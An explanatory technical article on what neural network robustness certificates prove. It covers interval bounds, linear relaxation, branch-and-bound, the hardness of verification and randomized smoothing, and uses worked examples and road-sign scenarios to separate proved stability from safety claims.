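# What Neural Network Certificates Prove and What Is Claimed for Them

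## What a certificate says, and the claims it is used to support

A neural network certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how one trained network behaves on a stated set of inputs. Most certificates concern image classifiers, which take in a picture as a list of numbers, compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. For a given picture, the certificate guarantees that no alteration below a stated size will change the label. A program, not a testing laboratory, produces the certificate from the network's parameters, and anyone who has the network and the program can compute it again.

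People now cite such guarantees when they argue for putting neural networks into machines that can hurt people. An annual competition compares the programs that compute these guarantees. Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), includes test problems from aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and traffic-sign recognition. Collins Aerospace, which supplied one of the problems, explains in the report that makers of safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance verification to win approval from the authorities. To judge an argument of this kind, a reader has to know what the certificate proves and what else the argument depends on.

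### Why tests against known attacks were not enough

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Two research groups independently described this weakness around 2013, and it affects many trained networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A network can therefore do well on thousands of ordinary test pictures and still fail on barely altered copies of them.

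An attacker searches for the alteration, usually by using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the picture would most increase the network's error. The attacker moves all the numbers slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Designers of defences ran this search against their own networks and reported robustness when it failed.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine such defences from a single conference. Seven had spoiled the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. One common design cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned picture was nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as though the cleaning step did nothing, and the search worked again.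 They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part, within the limits on alteration that the designers had set. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

Athalye and colleagues observed that defenders have a harder task than attackers, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No list of failed attacks can show that. Their case study left out two defences that came with proofs.

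One of those two came from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), who wanted to end what they called an arms race between attacks and defenses. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* computes a ceiling on the error that any attack, including one not yet invented, could cause by altering each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. The network misread 4.2% of unaltered digits. A strong attack within that limit raised the error to about 16%, and the proof showed that no such attack could raise it above 35%, so the true worst case lies somewhere in between.

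### The property in symbols

Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to a picture x, and x′ for an altered copy of that picture. The usual certificate establishes that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The formula means that every picture within distance ε of the original gets the same label as the original. Researchers call this local robustness because it concerns only the inputs near one x. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The pictures within that distance make up a norm ball of radius ε. More generally, the altered inputs that a certificate covers are called the perturbation set, which need not be a ball.

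*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the same property in terms of scores. The label cannot change if the winning label's score minus each rival's stays above zero everywhere in the ball. The difference between the winner's score and the runner-up's is the margin, and most certification methods work by finding a number that the margin provably never falls below in the ball.

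The changes a radius allows depend on the norm. A digital colour picture stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers. Researchers usually divide the numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031, then allows every number in the picture to rise or fall independently by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.

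Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Within the ball, each value can take 17 whole-number settings, or fewer if it starts close to 0 or 255. The ball therefore holds up to roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures, too many to test one by one.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 radius limits the combined change to the whole picture. On the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can shift a single colour value by 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two levels each. Shifting every value by eight levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, which is well outside that ball but still inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Neither ball contains the other, so a radius means very little without its norm.

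### Verifiers, attackers and certified accuracy

A specification is the formal statement a proof has to establish. It consists of a set of inputs and a condition the outputs must meet. In local robustness, for example, the set is the norm ball and the condition is that the label stays the same. The competition's oldest problems concern 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Their ten specifications limit the advice a network may give in particular flight situations.

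A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network meets a specification. It can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the network violates the specification) or no decision. A sound verifier never reports a proof when the network violates the specification. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or refutes every specification.

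*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likens unsoundness and incompleteness to the two errors of a statistical test, since an unsound verifier can pass a bad network and an incomplete one can fail a good one. So when an incomplete verifier returns no certificate, the network may be vulnerable, or the method may be too coarse to certify it. The competition's scoring reflects that unsoundness is the more serious error. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

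Completeness takes a lot of computation. For common types of network, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. Some methods also relax soundness by accepting a small, stated probability of certifying a picture wrongly. Li and colleagues give 0.1% as an example.

The norm ball is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Certificate research mostly assumes that the attacker knows the complete network, including its parameters, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy. The attacker may only alter the input, at the time of use, and only within the ball. This threat model excludes tampering with the training data, for instance.

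A certificate covers one picture. To describe a whole network, researchers report its certified accuracy, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines as the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a recent network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network labelled 5,719 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and 3,549 of these also received a certificate. The verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on another 134. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the share of pictures for which the network is both correct and stable.

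### A stable answer, a correct answer, a safe system

The formula compares two of the network's own answers, f(x′) and f(x), and does not include the correct answer. Brau and colleagues note that if a network confidently misclassifies an input, a certificate of this kind guarantees only that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. For example, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign would do the same for every input in that neighbourhood. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which can be certified at every input but is useless.

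Certified accuracy also takes correctness into account, because people have labelled the test pictures and the count excludes wrong answers. A car on the road has no such labels, so a certificate there shows that the network's answer is stable but not whether it is correct.

Safety concerns consequences, such as whether the car stops. The car can crash despite a correct reading if the reading arrives too late, and a map or a second sensor can make a wrong reading harmless by overruling it. The field's vocabulary obscures this. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, an early and influential paper, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) call a network's decision "safe" for a picture if a chosen family of manipulations cannot change the label within a chosen region. They explain that they settled on stability because image classification has no formal specification in the usual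 sense. The ideal is to agree with human perception, which nobody can write down as a formula. Their definition is exact, but a reader who sees only the title will take "safety" in its everyday meaning.

The habit has lasted. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes verifiers that sort networks into "safe" and "unsafe" according to whether a specification holds. One such specification is that a robot close to an obstacle does not choose the action that would make it collide. This is much closer to what people mean by safety than an unchanged label is, but it is still a property of the network alone, in the situations that the specification's author thought to list.

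### From the proved statement to the claim

Suppose that a verifier has certified a road-sign classifier at 8/255 on a photograph of a stop sign. The proved statement and a typical claim then look like this:

- Proved: for this network and this photograph, no change of up to eight grey levels per colour value alters the label.
- Claimed: the classifier is safe against manipulated road signs.

The example is close to real practice. The competition includes three networks that recognise 43 kinds of German road sign. Their proposers cite road safety as the motivation, and mention both adversarial examples and objects that hide part of a sign. The specifications cover three photographs for each network, at ℓ∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels. None of the specifications describes a partly hidden sign.

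Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white patches resembling graffiti on a real stop sign and made a classifier read it as another sign. They reasoned that an attacker may have no access to a car's computer but can always reach the objects beside the road. Such stickers change a few areas by far more than eight levels and leave the rest of the sign unchanged. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work among their reasons for concern, then prove a theorem about small changes to the pixels of handwritten digits. They openly call the norm a proxy for changes too small to see. The proxy gives mathematicians a definite problem to solve, but a reader who mistakes the motivation for the result will think the theorem covers stickers on road signs.

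Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a certificate improves security even where security remains incomplete, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards. The reply seems right, because a sound certificate rules out every future attack within its ball on the network it describes, which no amount of testing can do. The concern about wording also seems right. Raghunathan and colleagues made the more careful claim that certificates are "likely necessary" for machine learning in critical infrastructure, rather than sufficient.

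Getting from the proved statement to the claim requires five more premises. These are separate matters of fact, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a larger radius does not correct a wrong label.

1. Coverage: the certificates extend to the inputs that matter. The proof concerns one photograph, and the claim concerns every sign that the car will meet. A good score on a test set is only indirect evidence. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies widely between training runs that start from different random numbers, and that the better-than-average networks may lose their lead on a second test set.
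2. Attacker: whoever manipulates the sign stays inside the perturbation set. A sticker does not, and a rotated picture may not either. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who works in a different norm from the certificate's can slip past it.
3. Correctness: the certified answer is the right one. A picture that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate of its own, for the wrong label, and nothing in the certificate gives this away.
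4. Software: the network in the car computes what the verifier analysed. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules on counterexamples this year, because an input very close to the boundary between two labels can fall on either side depending on how a machine carries out the arithmetic.
5. System: the rest of the car turns a right answer into safe behaviour. Huang and colleagues held that the safety of a decision reduces to the correct behaviour of the learned component. For a road sign, that leaves out whether the camera finds the sign in the first place, and whether the car brakes in time once the classifier has read it.

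## Proving a property by bounding every neuron

All five premises assume that the statement has been proved. Most verifiers prove it by calculating limits on the values that a network's neurons can take as the input varies within the ball. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

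The last layer of neurons produces the scores, and the verifier's aim is to show that the margin stays above zero throughout the ball. A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
m = h1 − h2 − 0.3

The network outputs A when the margin m is above zero and B otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so m is 0.3 and the output is A. A certificate for this input at an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.12 must cover every x1 from 0.38 to 0.62 and every x2 from 0.18 to 0.42.

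### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, define it by a few rules. To add two intervals, for example, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To apply ReLU, one replaces any negative end with zero. In the example:

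1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56 and 0.62 + 0.42 = 1.04. Both ends are positive, so h1 has the same limits.
2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.38 − 0.42 = −0.04 and 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44. ReLU removes the negative part, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.44.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.56 − 0.44 − 0.3 = −0.18.

The lower limit is negative, so the method does not prove the property. Yet no input in the ball has a margin close to −0.18. The third step combines the smallest value of h1 (0.56) with the largest value of h2 (0.44), but the first occurs only when x1 is 0.38 and the second only when x1 is 0.62. An interval records the range of a neuron's values but not which input produces each value, so the method cannot account for the link between h1 and h2 when it subtracts one from the other.

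If we keep the link, we can calculate the exact minimum of m over the ball by considering two cases. When x1 is at least x2, the second neuron outputs x1 − x2, so m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.3 = 2x2 − 0.3. This is smallest at x2 = 0.18, where m is 0.06. When x1 is below x2, h2 is zero and m = x1 + x2 − 0.3. Both inputs are then at least 0.38, so m is at least 0.46. The exact minimum over the ball is therefore 0.06, and the answer is A everywhere in it.

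The same algebra gives the exact radius. The smallest margin within radius ε is 2(0.3 − ε) − 0.3, or 0.3 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.15. The interval bound, 0.3 − 4ε, falls twice as fast and reaches zero at ε = 0.075, so intervals can certify only half of the true radius.

Intervals lose precision, but they are fast to compute. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it works the same way on large networks as on small ones. The loss of precision can build up from layer to layer.

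### Linear relaxation

More precise methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, write each bound as a formula in the inputs rather than as a number, so terms such as x1 can still cancel.

The first neuron needs no approximation because its sum never falls below 0.56, so it is active throughout the ball and h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The second neuron is unstable, meaning it is active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. Its sum z = x1 − x2 ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, and ReLU bends at zero, so no single linear formula matches it over that range.

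Because m subtracts h2, a lower limit on m requires an upper limit on h2. The tightest straight line above the bent graph joins its two ends, running from 0 at z = −0.04 up to 0.44 at z = 0.44. Its slope is 0.44/0.48, or about 0.917, so

h2 ≤ 0.917(z + 0.04).

Putting this line in place of h2 gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.917(x1 − x2 + 0.04) − 0.3 = 0.083x1 + 1.917x2 − 0.337.

The x1 terms mostly cancel. The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are as small as the ball allows, at (0.38, 0.18), where it equals 0.04. This is above zero, so the certificate holds. This lower bound is 0.02 below the true minimum because h2 is 0.20 at this corner, while its linear upper bound is 0.22.

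In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing the neurons of each layer with lines until only the inputs remain. To draw the lines, it first needs limits on every neuron's sum, which it gets by applying the same procedure, or plain intervals, to the earlier layers. A neuron that enters the formula with a positive weight needs a line below its graph instead of above it. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, since it never rises above the graph.

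Every permitted slope gives a true limit, so a program can search for the slopes that give the best limit without risking soundness. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, uses gradients for this search, which attackers also use to find adversarial examples. Its developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it adjusts the limits on the intermediate layers and the output together.

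### Branch-and-bound and SMT verification

For the two-neuron network, the linear limit reaches zero at a radius of about 0.133. At ε = 0.14 it is −0.02, so linear relaxation finds no proof there, although the exact radius is 0.15. Branch-and-bound closes this gap by dividing the problem into cases that are easier to bound. The only obstacle was the bend in the second neuron's graph, so the verifier treats the two sides of the bend separately:

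- Neuron active: h2 = x1 − x2, so m = 2x2 − 0.3, which is at least 2 × 0.16 − 0.3 = 0.02.
- Neuron inactive: h2 = 0, so m = x1 + x2 − 0.3, which is at least 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.3 = 0.22.

Every input in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, and both limits are positive, so the certificate holds at 0.14. At 0.16 the limit in the first case drops to −0.02, and this time an actual input attains it. At (0.5, 0.14), h1 is 0.64 and h2 is 0.36, so m is −0.02 and the network outputs B. The verifier returns that input as a counterexample.

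With more neurons, the verifier repeats the procedure. It bounds each case and closes it if the limit is positive. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the case on another unstable neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each remaining case contains only linear formulas, whose exact minimum a standard algorithm can find. The search therefore always ends with an answer, which makes the method complete. The number of cases can double with each split, reaching 2ⁿ for n unstable neurons. Good limits reduce this number by closing many cases early, which is why α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound.

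*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes a related approach based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of automated reasoning that looks for values satisfying a logical formula about numbers. It searches the permitted set for an input that makes the network violate the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, its values before and after ReLU, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU rule. The program first repairs any variable outside its limits, then any pair that violates the rule. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after five failed attempts to repair the same pair. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the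 others, because each split tightens the limits on the remaining neurons. When a case is contradictory, the program finds which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex proved that 41 of 45 networks satisfied one property, using about 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. On eight easier questions, Reluplex took at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose program answered three and did not finish the rest within four hours.

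### What "verified" and "not verified" mean

| Method | Lower limit on m at ε = 0.12 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.18 | 0.075 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.04 | 0.133 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A "verified" verdict from any sound method, whether intervals or branch-and-bound, proves that every input in the ball gets the same label, at least in exact arithmetic, which real computers only approximate. A larger limit from a better method does not mean a safer network, since all three limits in the table describe the same network.

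The methods differ in what can be concluded when they fail. At a radius of 0.12, intervals give no certificate, even though no attack within that radius can succeed. Even when a method identifies a specific suspect input, that input may not violate the property. At 0.14, linear relaxation puts the worst case at (0.36, 0.16), with a margin of −0.02, but the real network has a margin of +0.02 there. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* describes the usual remedy. The verifier runs the suspect input through the actual system and, if the violation isn't real, refines its approximation and tries again.

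A network that a verifier fails to certify may still be robust. Only a counterexample shows that it is attackable, and if a complete method runs out of time, the question remains open. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a fair comparison of two networks uses the same verifier and time limit for both.

A counterexample is also much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If it does, the other program is wrong. If no program finds a counterexample, a faulty "verified" can go unnoticed. One entrant, ACT, looks for such faults by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the neurons' values stay within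 the bounds it calculated.

### Training networks to be easy to bound

Most networks are hard to certify unless they are designed for it. Mirman and colleagues report that for ordinarily trained networks, fast methods can verify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Researchers therefore often use certified training, which changes the network instead of the verifier.

The two-neuron network provides an example of such a change. Wherever x1 is at least x2, its margin is 2x2 − 0.3. A network with the single neuron h = ReLU(x2) and the margin 2h − 0.3 gives the same result there. Because x1 no longer enters through two neurons whose effects must cancel, interval bounds give the exact minimum of 0.06 at radius 0.12 and prove robustness at every radius below 0.15. The two networks are equally robust around (0.5, 0.3), but interval bounds can prove this only for the second.

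At (0, 0.2), however, the original network has a margin of −0.1 and answers B, while the simpler replacement has a margin of +0.1 and answers A. If B is correct, the replacement misclassifies an unaltered input that the original got right. Certified training often involves this kind of trade-off, because features that help a network tell ordinary inputs apart may also make it hard to bound.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on example inputs. Interval training instead reduces the error that the interval limits would allow. In the example, it would change the weights until the limit of −0.18 became positive, even though the actual margin is already 0.3. Because the intervals include combinations of values that no input can produce, interval training also adjusts the weights to guard against those combinations, which often makes the network less accurate.

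MTL-IBP (multi-task learning with interval bound propagation) reduces the pressure by minimising a weighted average of two errors, one from the worst altered input that an attack finds and the other from the interval limits. In the example, at a radius of 0.12, a perfect attack would lower the margin to 0.06, while the interval limit is −0.18. A low weight on the interval error lets the network fit the data more freely but makes it harder to bound, so researchers adjust the weight and then use branch-and-bound to certify the finished network. Relying partly on attacks in training does not weaken the certificate, because the two errors are used only in training and the certificate comes from the verifier.

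### What intervals can never prove

Certified training raises the question of whether a network can be both accurate and easy to bound. When Mirman and colleagues studied this in 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. They asked whether using intervals partly caused this gap, and proved two theorems.

The first result concerns three points on a line: −2 and 2, which should get one label, and 0, which should get the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the best possible radius around each is 1. A small network can achieve this radius with an output that rises in a straight line from −1 at −2 to +1 at 0, then falls in a straight line to −1 at 2. Mirman and colleagues proved that every ReLU network, whatever its size or design, has some radius below 1 at which interval analysis fails to certify at least one of the three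 points.

If the network is correct at every radius below 1, its output must be exactly zero at −1 and 1, where the label has to change. One can prove that whenever two inputs lead to the same output, some interval strictly between them has calculated limits that include that output. The limits for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include zero, although the true output is positive throughout it. The certificate fails on that interval, and training cannot fix this.

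The 2021 theorem only rules out certifying every radius up to the edge, and most applications need less than that. The same three researchers had shown in 2020 that suitable networks can approximate continuous functions while remaining easy to analyse with intervals.

The second theorem sets a stricter limit but covers only networks with one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. It uses points spaced 2 apart whose labels alternate. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot certify such a network on 2/α + 5 (rounded up) or more of these points. The limit applies from 9 points at a radius of 0.5, and from 25 at 0.1. A one-hidden-layer network that is robust at these points always exists, so the proof method causes the failure.

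Mirman and colleagues think the theorems help explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The evidence is indirect, because the stronger theorem does not apply to practical image classifiers, which have many layers. Neither theorem limits linear relaxation or branch-and-bound.

### Why complete verification is hard

Branch-and-bound does not have this limitation, but it can take too long, and there is reason to think that no complete method can avoid this. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on the input and output. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus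 NP question.

The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3, a ReLU neuron helps to compute

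y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds up these values. Its output equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied, so a program that could decide whether any input produces that output would also solve 3-SAT.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof has to rule out. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero does this, because within that range the equation holds only at 0 and 1. The condition that Katz and colleagues printed for this purpose fails because an input of one half also satisfies it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of their proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer.

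The other half of the proof has to show that evidence for a "yes" can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues offered the violating input itself as evidence. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) objects that the input's values are real numbers, and that without a limit on how long they take to write down, a search for them might never end. The repaired proof instead uses a list of which ReLU neurons are active and which are inactive. With those fixed, only linear conditions remain, and a computer can check them quickly. Branch-and-bound works through the same choices.

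A certificate corresponds to the answer "no", meaning that no violating input exists. A "yes" has short evidence, but no known form of evidence for "no" is always short. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. But unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Intervals and linear relaxation are fast because they give up completeness.

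Verification is not known to need exponential time. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied a brute-force method that goes through all the regions in which a network behaves like a single linear formula. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like n raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d. They proved that this method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cm, where m is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

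In October 2026, a month after Froese and colleagues last revised their paper, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the consequences. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but still takes far longer than the polynomial time considered fast. Results that assumed the hypothesis, including the one that brute force is the best possible method, have lost their support but may still be true.

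The proof that verification is NP-complete does not use the hypothesis, so it still holds. The new algorithm also does not automatically speed up verification. Fortnow points out that it applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives rather than to all problems in NP, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow notes that P versus NP remains unsolved and predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat the search methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use. Reluplex uses a technique from those methods to trace a contradiction back to the split that caused it.

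## Certificates from random noise and from limited sensitivity

Methods that track limits from neuron to neuron take longer on larger networks, and the fast ones tend to become less precise as networks get deeper. Two other kinds of certificate avoid this tracking. Randomized smoothing uses only a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. Lipschitz certificates use a known limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Both work best in the ℓ2 norm.

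### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns an existing network, the base network, into a new classifier. To classify a picture, a program adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base network on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It returns the label that the base network gives most often. This procedure approximates the smoothed classifier g, where g(x) is the label that the base network is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x.

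If x′ is close to x, the noisy copies of the two pictures overlap heavily, so the votes cannot differ much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* makes this exact. Let pA be the probability that the base network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

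Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number falls less than z standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. In practice, programs rarely estimate pB. They set it to 1 − pA, the worst case, in which one other class gets all the remaining probability. The formula then shortens to r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

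### Why the radius holds

Suppose an attacker moves the picture x a distance t in some direction. We know only that the base network answers A on at least 90% of the noisy copies of x. In the proof, we find the network that fits this fact and whose share of A answers falls the most after the move.

The worst-case network answers A on the noisy pictures that are most common before the move relative to after it. With Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a noisy picture lies in the attacker's direction, so the network has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with A on the near side and B beyond it. For A to get 90% of the votes at x, the boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. Moving the picture a distance t toward the boundary lowers A's share to Φ(1.28 − t/σ). The share is about 68% after a move of 0.4 and 50% after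 a move of 0.64, at which point the label can change.

Every other base network with the same vote keeps at least this share, so the certificate holds for networks of any size or design. The vote alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary network has the same vote and changes its answer at 0.64.

A smoothed network may be much more robust than its certified radius indicates. For example, if inputs lie on a line, the base network could output B in an interval centered on x and A everywhere else, with the interval just narrow enough that A wins slightly more than half the votes at x. Moving the input away from x in either direction puts less of the noise inside the interval, so A's share of the votes rises. The smoothed label is therefore A everywhere, but the formula gives a radius close to zero at x.

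### What the sampled certificate proves

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it. The program usually draws 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label, then 100,000 fresh ones to count that label's votes. It uses the count to calculate a lower limit on pA that has at most a chance α, usually 0.001, of being too high. If the limit is above one half, the program returns the label and a radius. Otherwise it abstains. A limit of 0.9 requires about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes.

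Even if all 100,000 copies agree, pA may be less than 1. They would all agree about once in 22,000 attempts if pA were 0.9999, and about once in a thousand if it were 0.99993. The program therefore cannot put pA above roughly 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ, or about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Using ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 2.2. Even a base network that gives every input the same label, and is therefore robust at any distance, would receive a radius of only about 1.9 with 100,000 copies.

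The guarantee applies to g, not the base network, so a product that runs the base network once per picture to save time has no certificate. To get a useful radius, the base network must recognise heavily distorted pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that this typically means training it on noisy examples. More noise allows larger radii but hides more detail. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifiers in the 2019 paper labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

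The guarantee also has a failure probability, α, for each input. With α at 0.001, a set of 10,000 certified inputs may include about ten false certificates, with no way to tell which they are. The randomness comes from the program's noise, not the choice of picture, so the same probability applies to a picture that an attacker has prepared, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. Rerunning the program and keeping the largest radius invalidates the guarantee, because every run adds another chance of error. Setting α to one in a million would make false certificates much rarer and, in the worked example, would shrink the radius by less than 1%.

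An attacker can also exploit abstention, which may be as bad as a wrong answer when a car is approaching a stop sign. A change inside the certified radius cannot alter g's label, but it can bring the vote so close to even that the program abstains.

### The price in network runs

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 pictures in the standard ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so many processors can share them. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A prediction without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

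The amount of computation matters more for larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the 10,000 to 100,000 samples used in the earlier analysis as infeasible for large classifiers. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) considered even 2,000 runs per input too computationally demanding for many deployments.

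Both 2026 papers replace most of the sampling with an approximation that takes less computation, which changes the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote. They compare its predictions with real votes on a set of calibration pictures and use the differences to set an amount to subtract from every later prediction. One run then replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. But the proof assumes that each new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, which isn't true of a picture that an attacker has already altered. Ordinary smoothing makes no assumption about where a picture came from.

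Zargarbashi and colleagues allow for altered pictures and assume only that the originals resemble the calibration set. Their method guarantees that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share will be approved even though an attacker has changed the answer. In an ImageNet test with this share set at 5%, the method approved 56% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 using 51 runs each, while full smoothing certified 70% using 2,000 runs. They state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input or class, so all the false approvals could fall on a single class, such as stop signs.

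### Large pictures and other norms

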